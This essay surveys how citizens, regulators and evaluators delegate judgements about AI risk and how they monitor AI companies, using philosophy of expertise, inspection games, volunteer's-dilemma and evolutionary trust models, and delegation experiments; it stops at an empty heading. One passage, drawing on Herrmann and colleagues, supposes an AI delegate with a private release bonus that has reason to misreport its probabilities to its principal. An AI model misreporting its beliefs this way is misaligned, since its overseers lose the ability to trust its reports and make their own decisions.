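# How people delegate judgements about AI risk to experts and institutions, and how well they monitor them

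## What it means to delegate a judgement about AI risk

People delegate a judgement about AI risk when they rely on somebody else to work out how dangerous an AI system is or to decide what to do about it. They rely on AI companies' safety teams, outside organisations that test models, government institutes and regulators, and well-known researchers. Almost everyone delegates, because testing a large model takes specialist skill, a lot of computing power and access that only its developer can grant.

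Economists and political scientists have long studied delegation as the principal–agent problem. The principal is the person or group who relies on someone else, the agent, to judge or decide. "Agent" now also means software that acts on its own, so "delegate" is clearer. The problem is that the delegate usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may want something different.

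### Who answers for whom

A citizen has a stake in whether a new AI model is safe to release but can't judge that herself, so she leaves the question to the legislators she votes for. Most legislators know little more about machine learning than she does, but they can pass a law that gives the question to a regulator, or fund a government institute with technical staff. The institute's staff may test the model themselves, and may also rely on an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests the AI company's models or reviews its safety claims. The evaluator works with whatever access the company allows and accepts the company's word on many things, such as how it trained the model and whether the version being tested is the one it will sell. The company's own safety team is last in this chain, and it can run far more tests and examine the model's internals.

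In the chain of delegation from citizens to an AI company's safety team, each party in between acts for the one before it and delegates to the one after it. But the safety team works for the company's management, who decide whether to release a system and profit from releasing it. The people with the best evidence therefore answer to managers whose interests differ from the citizens'. Where no law requires approval before release, the regulator has no say in the decision. Management decides on its own staff's advice, and everyone else finds out afterwards.

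### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a general account of the citizen's position. At best, she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe the model is safe. Her evidence is about the expert and adds nothing to the case for the model's safety. Such a chain of reliance has to end with someone who holds the actual evidence, in the release case usually a member of the safety team.

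A layperson who relies on an expert may not have done the inquiry, may lack the talent ever to do it, and may be unable to follow the expert's reasons when she hears them. Hardwig thinks her belief can still be rational, and that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts rely on each other in the same way within their own fields. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Contributors to a company's risk report (its published argument that the risk from its current models is at a stated level) can easily be in the same position. The biologist who tested a model's knowledge of pathogens may not know whether the chapter on the model's internal computations is sound.

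On Hardwig's account, a layperson can check an expert only by asking other experts, which refines her dependence but does not end it. He concludes that she cannot rationally refuse to defer to people she acknowledges as experts. He allows an exception where she has grounds to think that an expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. Such charges carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow specialist, because the specialist can test the argument itself. The exception applies widely in AI, because many of the best-informed people work for the firms whose products they assess.

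Hardwig offers little guidance for cases where experts disagree. The layperson must suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis, unless she can find a way to rank the experts.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*, though only moderately. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to decide which of two rival experts to believe. Suppose a company's safety team says its new model gives an untrained person no real help in making a biological weapon, and an outside evaluator says it does.

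The novice can begin with the arguments. Most of what the two sides say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true. For example, she cannot tell whether a set of test questions captures the skills that laboratory work demands. But she can observe how each side responds to the other. If the evaluator has a rebuttal for each of the company's points and the company never answers the evaluator's main objection, she has some reason to think that the evaluator knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because a company can pay for them.

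She might also count heads. Three more institutes announce that they agree with the company: how much should that move her? On Goldman's analysis it depends on whether they would have noticed had the company been wrong. Say an expert calls a safe model safe nine times in ten, and a dangerous model safe three times in ten. Her verdict of "safe" multiplies the odds that the model is safe by three. A second expert, equally good and working independently, raises the factor to nine. But if the second expert echoes the first in 80% of cases, whether the first is right or wrong, the factor stays at three. With H for the claim, and X and Y for the two experts' belief in it, the second opinion adds something only if

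P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

An institute can meet this condition by running its own tests or by checking the company's results for errors the company missed, but not by reading the summary and accepting it.

People can also judge experts by their credentials and by third-party ratings. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that its holder shares their methods and basic beliefs, so the same worry about independence applies. For AI risk, credentials also seldom cover the whole claim. A doctorate in virology is evidence that someone understands biological weapons, but hardly any evidence that they know how to draw hidden knowledge out of a language model.

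Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also choose to sponsor work on their better drugs. In the dispute over the weapon, the company stands to earn money from a verdict of "safe". The evaluator may have interests too, if it hopes for more work from the company or if its donors expect alarming findings. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice can then learn very little from agreement within the field.

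He thinks the best evidence may be the experts' past record. Anyone may later be able to assess a claim that only specialists can assess today. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, if a safety team says users will not get past a new model's safeguards and users do so within a week, the novice can count that against the team.

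*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) replies to this line of work by arguing that we should give up on the problem of how novices can decide which experts to trust, since attempts to solve it do not reliably take people from doubt to a better-justified judgement. Mizrahi raises a different objection in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He reads the empirical evidence as showing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases. His objection has more force against forecasts of what AI systems will do in ten years than against a report of what a model did in a test last month.

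### Why the results do not settle it

For the gravest risks, people cannot rely even on an expert's track record. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is a common example, because the car runs but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part. Medicine is often another. Hardwig remarks that he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent.

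Assurance that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe is an extreme credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after they have bought it. Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless rival has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful company has a 99.9% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the careless one still has a chance of about 90%. A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for the careful company as for the careless one, so it is weak evidence of care. Caution is no easier to judge, because when a company withholds a model as too dangerous, the public never sees what the model would have done.

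People who delegate judgements about AI risk can check smaller claims, such as those about safeguards or error rates, within weeks, and can track how often the expert or institution is right. It is an open question how well a good record on these claims predicts good judgement about rare and terrible cases.

### Taking someone's word and handing over the choice

Deference means adopting an expert's judgement without checking the reasons for it. A principal can defer to an expert about the facts and still make the decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out when deferring about the facts is equivalent to delegating the decision. They model the delegate as an AI system and both parties as ideal maximisers of expected utility, but the reasoning applies equally to a human expert.

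When a principal and her delegate want the same things and face the same choices, she should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the delegate's beliefs. Total trust means that, for any quantity X, if she learns that the delegate expects X to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t as well. When the two have different values, handing over every decision is much harder to justify, because it requires their values to be almost perfectly aligned.

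One of their small examples can be read as a decision about whether to release a model. The principal thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model or withholding a dangerous one is worth 1 to her, and either mistake is worth −1, so her expected value from deciding alone is 0. A delegate with the same values assigns 80% probability to "safe" when the model is safe and 90% to "dangerous" when it is dangerous. He therefore chooses correctly in both cases, so her expected value from delegating is 1.

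If the delegate now receives a private bonus for releasing models, he expects −0.8 plus the bonus from releasing a dangerous one and 0.8 from withholding it. While the bonus is below 1.6, he still withholds it, and the principal loses nothing from the difference in their values. Above 1.6, he releases everything, and delegating is again worth 0 to her, even though his beliefs are as accurate as before. She could still get the full value of 1 by asking him for his probabilities and making the choice herself if he reports them honestly, but the bonus gives him a reason not to.

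The lower range of the bonus illustrates a more encouraging result from Herrmann and colleagues. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite a real difference in values, if the delegate knows enough more than the person delegating. Whether it is rational to delegate to an AI company therefore depends a good deal on how large the company's gain from release is compared with the harm it would itself suffer from a mistake.

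### Trust and monitoring

"Trust" can mean an attitude, the confidence that people report to pollsters, or a behaviour, where one party trusts another to the extent that it checks less often. The behavioural definition is well suited to formal modelling. The two meanings are easily confused, but people can have one kind of trust without the other. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI companies may never read anything they publish, while a regulator who thinks highly of a company may inspect it every month.

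Monitoring means spending time, money or attention to find out whether a delegate is doing the job well. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the United States Congress monitors government agencies. In a "police patrol", the principal looks for problems through regular inspections. In a "fire alarm", the principal sets up rules and procedures that let other people complain, and acts when they do. Congress finds it hard to observe what agencies are doing, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it is more efficient to let affected interests do the watching. A legislature that seldom inspects agencies has therefore not necessarily abandoned its duty. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a continuing dispute between scholars who assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation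 amounts to abdication, and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this.

For AI, a patrol would be a government institute that tests every major model on a schedule. Alarms include protected channels for company employees, incident reports from users, and outside researchers who publish the flaws they find. Alarms take few resources to run, but they work only if somebody notices the problem, has a reason to speak and does so in time. People notice when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are unlikely to notice that a company has been careless in testing its models for weapons risks. If the first sign of that carelessness is a catastrophe, the alarm comes too late. The credence-good problem is therefore a reason to use patrols for the gravest risks, or at least to have alarms that people inside the company who can see the work can raise.

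### What makes a delegate accountable

Monitoring produces information, but someone still has to act on it. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to test. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that hears the actor's account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Another body may impose them. Audit offices, for example, commonly expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

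By this standard, a risk report on a company's website is not enough for accountability, because the company has not explained itself to anyone in particular and no one has the standing to demand an answer. Bovens notes that openness gives a forum information but does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise it. If a law requires the company to send the same report to a regulator that can question its staff and fine it, the arrangement meets every part of the definition. A voluntary arrangement can also qualify, since Bovens accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself. An outside evaluator invited by the company, even one whose staff work inside it, could serve as a forum if it is free to ask questions and pass judgement, and if a bad verdict would have consequences for the company.

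The forum that holds someone to account also need not be the principal who delegated to them. Courts, for example, hold officials to account without delegating anything to them. This matters for AI because many of the people a bad release would harm cannot question a company themselves, so someone else would have to do it for them.

Researchers have studied delegation and monitoring with formal models, laboratory experiments, surveys, documentary records and field trials, and in 2026 there are also case reports from inside AI companies. Models show what follows from assumptions about costs and motives. Experiments and field trials can show cause and effect, though mostly among students, officials or factories. Surveys measure trust as an attitude much better than they measure whether people check on those they trust. Few studies look directly at how people monitor those who judge AI risk.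 Of the works above, only the one by Herrmann and colleagues is about AI. In that work the AI system is the delegate, whereas in the release decision the delegate has to judge the AI system.

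## Models of when checking pays

Checking on a delegate takes time and money and often finds nothing wrong, so checking everything would mostly be wasted effort. But never checking would invite abuse. Economists and game theorists have built models to work out how much a sensible principal would check and how the delegate would respond.

### One principal deciding alone

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system to read scans and has only the developer's word that the system is safe. Its managers think there is a 5% chance that the developer skimped on testing, in which case the errors will cost the hospital $400,000. An independent test costs $10,000 and would reveal the problem in time. On average the test saves 5% of $400,000, or $20,000, so it is worth buying. In general, with p for the chance of bad conduct, L for the loss that a check would avoid and k for the cost of checking, a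 principal should check when

p × L > k.

The hospital should therefore skip the test if it thinks the chance of bad conduct is below k/L, which is 2.5% here. If the test would catch only half of all problems, the threshold doubles to 5%. A principal who trusts her delegate estimates a lower p and will check less, but high stakes can justify checking even a delegate she trusts highly.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most voters have little reason to inform themselves about politics, because acquiring information takes effort and a single vote almost never changes the result. This is known as rational ignorance. The same reasoning can apply to a citizen checking on an AI company. Suppose she values escaping an AI catastrophe at $10 million, thinks there is a 1% chance that the company is careless enough to cause one, and has a one in a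 million chance of finding something that would change what the company does. Checking is then worth 10 cents to her, and reading a single risk report would take her an evening. If 50 million people are in the same position, the total value of her checking to all of them is $5 million, but she has little reason to do it because she receives so small a share.

This citizen never checks on the company, but she may still expect it to behave badly. A low rate of checking is good evidence of trust only among people who would gain something by checking.

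Paying for checks can use up everything a principal stood to gain, even if she can act on what she learns. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a principal who can pay for a second opinion on a delegate's work, such as a client who buys computer code from an AI service and can't see whether it used its best model or a cheap one. In their simplest numerical example, good work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the delegate 1, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The principal can tell them apart only by paying 1 for an inspection. If the delegate were sure to do good work, the two could gain 1 between them. But the principal has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so she is left with nothing.

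Random inspection gets most of the gain back. If she inspects one job in ten and pays 10 whenever an inspected job turns out well, the delegate still expects to earn 1, and she keeps 0.9. She would do better to inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100. Garbuz and colleagues prove that there may therefore be no best contract with random inspection, because the principal can always gain a little by inspecting less and promising more. The delegate would have to believe in a huge payment that almost never comes. The problem goes away if the principal is not allowed to pay more for inspected work than for uninspected work.

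Oversight can also change how a delegate works. *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) compares a principal who leaves a decision entirely to a biased expert with one who keeps the right to interrupt him and decide for herself. She can see everything he learns, but she can't tell him where to look. The right to interrupt helps her when their interests are far apart, but it can hurt her when their interests are close, because an expert who expects an interruption may turn to a source that is less useful to her. This risk is more of a concern for a ministry that keeps second-guessing its own technical institute than for one overseeing a company that makes its money from releasing models.

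### A delegate who expects inspection

A developer decides whether to skimp partly by guessing whether anyone will check, but the hospital example treated the 5% chance of bad conduct as fixed. In the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement, the inspector chooses whether to check and the inspected party chooses whether to comply.

Suppose a government institute can inspect an AI company's safety testing. The company gains g, say $2 million, by skimping on its tests. If the institute inspects and finds the skimping, the company loses that gain and pays a penalty f of $6 million. An inspection costs the institute k, $1 million. If the company has been skimping, the inspection prevents a loss L of $20 million, which the institute treats as its own.

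No pair of fixed choices lasts. If the institute always inspects, the company complies, so the inspections are a waste and the institute stops them. The company then starts to skimp, which gives the institute a reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium, meaning a state where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, is one in which both are unpredictable and each leaves the other with nothing to choose between its options. For the company, skimping and complying are equally good when the institute inspects with a probability q such that

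(1 − q) × g = q × f, so q = g/(g + f).

With these numbers, the institute inspects 25% of the time. Inspecting is worth exactly what it costs the institute when the probability of skimping times L equals k, so the company skimps with probability k/L, or 5%. This is the same threshold as in the hospital's problem, except that the company's behaviour now settles there.

If the penalty triples to $18 million, the formula for q gives 10%, so the institute inspects less than half as often. The formula for skimping doesn't contain f, so the company still skimps 5% of the time. A heavier penalty makes skimping less attractive at any given rate of inspection, and the institute responds by inspecting less until skimping is as attractive as before. The average loss from undetected skimping rises from $0.75 million to $0.9 million, while the institute's average spending on inspections falls from $0.25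 million to $0.1 million, so the total stays at $1 million.

The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that penalties have no effect on crime. Rauhut, a sociologist, explains this by the way each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Punishment changes the offender's payoffs, so it affects how much inspectors check. By the same logic, the offender's gain has no effect on crime either. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats this as part of the same paradox. A company with ten times as much to gain from skimping would be inspected more but would skimp no more often.

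The company skimps less when inspection is cheaper or the inspector has more at stake. If the institute can do the same inspection for $0.5 million, the company skimps 2.5% of the time. If the institute suffers only a tenth of the harm, so that its L is $2 million, the company skimps half the time. An institute that suffers less than $1 million of the harm never inspects, so the company always skimps.

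Several authors have objected to the claim about penalties. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, which applies the game to tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, if the institute keeps the fines it collects, inspecting a company that skimps is worth L + f, and the probability of skimping becomes k/(L + f), which falls from 3.8% to 2.6% when the penalty triples. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game using payoffs drawn from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending. *Finite population dynamics* claims that the paradox disappears in finite populations.

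The result also depends on the institute being free to cut back. Suppose a law obliges it to inspect 26% of the time. The company then never gains by skimping, and the total cost is $0.26 million instead of $1 million. With the heavier penalty, an inspection rate of 11% would be enough, so under a fixed rate the heavier penalty saves money without allowing more harm. This is a good argument for putting police patrols on a fixed schedule, because once the company complies, inspections find nothing, and an institute that can set its own schedule will be tempted to drop them.

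An inspector who can commit in advance also needs the right motive. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* studies the version in which the inspector moves first and still finds counterintuitive effects. A plausible reason for the effect in its title is that an inspector who earns a bonus for each catch would earn none if she deterred everyone, so she does best to inspect slightly less often than full deterrence requires.

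### Many people who could check

Often several organisations could do the same check. Ten institutes, newspapers and large customers might each be able to find out whether a company's safety tests were sound, and all ten would benefit if any of them did. Each is therefore tempted to free ride, that is, to leave the work to the others and still benefit from it.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this situation. Each of N players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to pay a cost c. If at least one of them pays, everyone receives a benefit b. If no one does, everyone gets nothing. A player who is sure that somebody else will check should stay at home, and a player who is sure that nobody will should check. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each player checks with some probability that makes the two options equally good. Checking brings b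 − c for certain, and not checking brings b unless all of the others also stay at home. The options are therefore equal when the chance that all N − 1 others stay at home is c/b. It follows that the chance that nobody checks at all is

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

Suppose that a check costs a tenth of what it is worth to each player.

| Players who could check | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
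|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 10%. The average number of checks hardly changes, so a larger group wastes about as much effort on duplicate checks and leaves the job undone more often. The players also gain nothing on average from free riding, since each can expect 0.9 times the benefit, exactly what she would have got by always checking.

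Diekmann linked his game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968. For AI, the cost of checking matters at least as much as the size of the group. If a check costs half of its value to each player, the chance that nobody checks is 25% with two players and 46% with ten. If a check costs more than it is worth to each player, as it does for Downs's voters, nobody checks, however much the group would gain.

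The players can escape the dilemma by agreeing who will check. If all ten know that one institute is responsible, it checks every time and still gains 0.9, while the other nine gain 1. Publishing a list of who has tested what would also help, because the dilemma arises when each player has to guess whether another has already checked. If an outside evaluator wrongly assumes that the government institute has tested for weapons risks, it will spend its time elsewhere.

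Larger groups don't always do worse. *Let George Do It* says it is easy to find large groups that have overcome free riding, and Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke note that empirical and theoretical work has found benefits from larger groups in some collective tasks. Diekmann's game also assumes that a second check adds nothing, although Goldman's argument implies that a second, independent opinion on a company's safety claims can be very useful. Experiments are needed to test whether real people play the equilibrium.

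### Trust that grows over repeated dealings

Users deal with the same AI developers repeatedly, so they can start by checking and then check less once a developer has proved reliable. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this process, defining trust as reduced monitoring. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better, so successful strategies spread.

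A developer in their model is either safe or unsafe throughout. Safety costs a developer extra, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty when a user adopts its system. Users meet a developer for a number of rounds and follow one of five strategies:

- Always adopt: use the system every round and never check.
- Never adopt.
- Always check: adopt in the first round, check every round, and go on adopting only if the developer was safe in the round before.
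- Trust after a good record: begin by always checking, but after a run of safe rounds adopt without question and check only now and then. A user who catches the developer being unsafe goes back to checking.
- Distrust after a bad record: begin by always checking, but after a run of unsafe rounds refuse to adopt and check only now and then in case the developer has improved.

In the main examples a safe system is worth 4 per round to the user, and adoption is worth 4 to the developer. The value of an unsafe system to the user is 4 times a "harm factor" of −0.2, which makes it a loss of 0.8. The game lasts ten rounds, a run means three rounds, and a user who has made up her mind checks 25% of the time. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty in many of the runs is 0.1. With e for the cost of a check, these are the average payoffs per round:

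| User's strategy | User, if developer is safe | User, if developer is unsafe | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always check | 4 − e | −0.08 − e | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trust after a good record | 4 − 0.475e | −0.08 − e | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrust after a bad record | 4 − e | −0.08 − 0.475e | 3.5 | 0.39 |

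If users check, they abandon an unsafe developer after one of the ten rounds, so they suffer a tenth of the harm. Three checks at the start and a 25% chance of a check in each of the seven later rounds give an average of 4.75 checks in ten rounds, or 0.475 per round.

From the table one can work out when it pays a user to stop checking altogether. Let a be the share of developers who are safe. Compared with a user who trusts after a good record, a user who never checks gains

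0.475 × e × a + (1 − a) × (e − 0.72).

The first term is what she gains by skipping checks when the developer is safe. The second covers unsafe developers, with whom she also gains by skipping checks but suffers an extra 0.72 of harm. If a check reduces her payoff by 0.5, the expression is positive once about 48% of developers are safe. If a check reduces it by only 0.1, the expression is positive only above about 93%. So when checks are burdensome, users stop checking while about half of developers are still unsafe. The exact percentages depend on numbers that Bashir and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the numbers chosen.

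Developers respond to how many users check. Suppose that all users adopt at first and that a share x of them never check. A safe developer earns 3.5 per user, while an unsafe one earns 3.9 from each user who never checks and 0.39 from each of the rest, so safety earns more as long as x is below about 89%. One checking user in eight is therefore enough to keep developers safe, even though the penalty is only a fifth of what safety costs them. The other seven are protected without checking, and each user who checks could save money by stopping, which is the free rider problem again. Bashir and colleagues prove that a state in which all users keep checking and all developers are safe is never stable, because users who stop checking do slightly better.

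They find three simple outcomes that can last, each under its own conditions:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts. This is stable when unsafe systems harm the user, so that the harm factor is negative.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts. This is stable when users still get some benefit from an unsafe system and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody adopts without checking. This is stable when the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

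The conditions for the first and last of these can hold at the same time, and which one a society ends up in then depends on where it starts.

Their simulations track the population over time, with the penalty set at 0.1. When checks cost little, developers become and stay safe, and the most common users are those who distrust developers after a bad record. The penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, so developers in these runs stay safe only because some users still check. When a check costs 0.5, behaviour moves in cycles. Users stop checking safe developers to save money, developers then turn unsafe, users who check do better and spread, and developers become safe again. When a check costs 1, most users never check at first, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses permanently.

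The group also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error, and in these simulations safety held at higher checking costs. These learners sometimes try a strategy at random, so a few users are always checking. With the standard settings, safety broke down only when a check cost about 2. When users experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. When users learned faster, they stopped checking sooner and safety broke down earlier. A society may therefore benefit from having some people who check from habit or professional duty, whether or not they benefit from it at the moment.

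No developer in this model can behave well until people trust it and then cut corners, but an earlier model by an overlapping group includes that strategy. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models two equal partners who each choose every round whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. Trusting players check every round until they have seen three more cooperative acts than selfish ones, and then check 25% of the time. Exploiters cooperate until they have earned that trust and then betray it. The paper's formula implies that, in a 50-round game, an exploiter gets away with 4 betrayals on average before the other player stops cooperating. If trusting players check only 4% of the time, it gets away with about 21.

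Trusting players remained common even when exploiters were present, and they raised cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was strong. They also coped better with honest mistakes, because they often failed to notice them, whereas two players who always check and always retaliate can keep retaliating against each other for many rounds after a single error. But lowering the rate of later checks from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game with the strongest temptation, and increased it in the milder games. An AI company that could gain a lot by skimping is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a good record is a reason to check it less often but a poor reason to stop checking. Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and the checking rate in advance, and their players never regain trust once they have lost it.

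### When other people bear the harm

The harm factor in *Trust or Check?* measures how much an unsafe system harms its user. That fits a chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice, but not a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, because the ordinary user of that model gets good service while other people bear the risk.

Bashir and colleagues do not model harm to third parties, but their stability result allows an inference about it. Suppose an unsafe system gives its user a benefit of 4 per round, the same as a safe one, and causes an expected loss of 400 per round, spread evenly over a million people including him. His share of the loss is 0.0004, so the system is still worth 3.9996 to him and his harm factor is almost 1. When the harm factor is positive, unsafe but widely adopted systems are stable whenever the penalty is below the cost of safety. Similarly, in the finite-population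 runs with a harm factor of +0.2, users adopted anyway, and only strong punishment made developers safe.

This condition does not depend on the cost of checking. Even if checks were free, a user who discovered the danger and stopped using the system would give up almost 4 a round to avoid a loss to himself of 0.0004. Bashir and colleagues recommend making checks cheaper through audits, standard documents and independent evaluations, and their model supports this for risks to the user. For risks to others, cheaper checks help only if somebody other than a self-interested user acts on the results, such as a user who cares about strangers, a journalist or a regulator. A separate problem is how people who are far away or not yet born could get someone to act for them.

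The outcome then depends entirely on the penalty, which their model applies automatically. In practice, somebody has to discover the violation first. If a regulator catches one unsafe developer in ten, the fine has to exceed 5 for the average penalty to exceed a safety cost of 0.5. That is more than the 4 a developer earns from adoption, and a company that has caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay it.

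### Regulators with interests of their own

Regulators also have to decide whether enforcement is worth the effort. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds them to the game as a third population, alongside users and developers. These regulators can be private audit firms as well as public bodies, since governments may delegate enforcement to for-profit firms.

In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement costs money and brings the regulator nothing, so regulators never enforce the rules and developers never comply, however severe the official penalty. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they still benefit from them and reject them otherwise.

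Alalawi and colleagues then have the government reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In one set of runs, the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing the offender, enforcement costs 0.5, and every user adopts. Regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. An offender loses 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so developers comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Behaviour therefore cycles endlessly: enforcement makes developers safe, regulators lose their rewards because there is nobody to catch, they stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again. This is the inspection game with larger populations, and the threshold for enforcement is again the cost of inspection divided by the inspector's gain from catching an offender.

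Their other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Since funding follows adoption, a lax regulator then loses its funding. With funding worth 4 and enforcement costing 0.5, a regulator does better to enforce if more than one user in eight behaves this way, even when every developer is already safe. That breaks the cycle, and the simulations reach safe development and full adoption. The remedy fails when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding is worth. Alalawi and colleagues think such high costs are plausible for AI, because evaluators of the largest models must compete with the companies for hardware and skilled staff.

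The good result requires users to know, without having to check, which regulators are doing their job, so the original problem of knowing whom to trust recurs with regulators. Users in this version also choose only between conditional trust and staying away. If unsafe systems still benefited them, users who adopted regardless would do better than conditional trusters whenever the regulator was lax, and would undermine the arrangement. Finally, a tax-funded government institute doesn't automatically lose money when the public loses confidence in it.

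### Imperfect checks and single chances

In most of these models, a check reveals the truth. Real safety tests can miss a dangerous capability, and this changes some of the results. Suppose the institute in the inspection game detects skimping in only one inspection out of five. Even if it inspects constantly, a company that skimps has only a 20% chance of getting caught. With the $6 million penalty, it takes a 25% chance to deter the company, so it always skimps. If the penalty rises to $18 million, a 10% chance is enough, and skimping falls to 25% of the time. Heavier penalties therefore do reduce cheating when inspections are poor, and a government that can't yet test AI systems well has more reason to want them.

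The models also assume that the probability of harm is fairly well known. The hospital could put p at 5% because other hospitals had bought similar systems. For a catastrophe that has never happened, one expert may say 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. If the loss is $10 trillion, a check that was sure to prevent it would be worth $100 billion on the first estimate and $1 billion on the second. Either figure would justify a large testing programme, but it is doubtful whether the tests would find the danger and whether anyone would act on the results.

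In the evolutionary models, a user who meets an unsafe developer loses 0.8 and changes her strategy, and others copy her if she does well. This reasonably describes how customers come to distrust an unreliable product. But with the gravest risks, the first bad round could leave people no chance to learn from it. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so there is also no large population of developers among whom safe conduct could spread by imitation.

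In these models, the people who check can also always act on what they find. Users can stop using a bad system, and regulators can impose penalties. An outside evaluator often has neither power, and it may depend on the company for access and its next contract. None of these models includes a company that chooses its own inspector or decides how much the inspector sees.

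## Laboratory experiments on delegation, blame and checking

In the models, a principal delegates because someone else knows more or can do the work more cheaply, and she checks their work when she expects to gain from it. Experiments with real money show that people also delegate to escape blame, and that many turn down free information about the harm they may be doing. More encouragingly, some people will pay to hold others to account even though they gain nothing from it.

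Many of these experiments are variations on the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money between herself and another participant, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep as much as she could, but many players share. Researchers change the circumstances to find out why players share and when they stop.

### Leaving the selfish choice to someone else

In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had principals choose repeatedly between dividing money with a recipient themselves and hiring a delegate to do it. Recipients received significantly less when delegates divided the money, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible because she didn't make the choice and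 the delegate feels that he is only carrying out orders.

Hiring may also matter. A principal who hires repeatedly can drop a delegate who gives too much away, so the delegates who keep getting work are likely to be the ones who share least. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, principals could not choose their delegates, and the delegates were about as selfish as the principals. When receivers could punish them, 8 of the 20 delegates who had to decide chose the selfish option, as did 6 of the 16 principals who decided for themselves. An AI company that can choose among outside evaluators is closer to the principals who hire, because it can go back to an evaluator who was lenient last time without having to ask for leniency.

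Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Who delegates?*, compared two games with the same possible payoffs, one of which also let players pursue the selfish payoff through a delegate. Almost everyone who used the delegate would otherwise have been generous, so the option increased selfish behaviour overall. Selfish players tended to prefer making the choice themselves. If officials behave the same way, appointing conscientious ones is only a partial safeguard, because a minister who would hesitate to approve a risky AI model herself may be willing to leave the approval to a body that she expects to grant it.

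### Who gets punished

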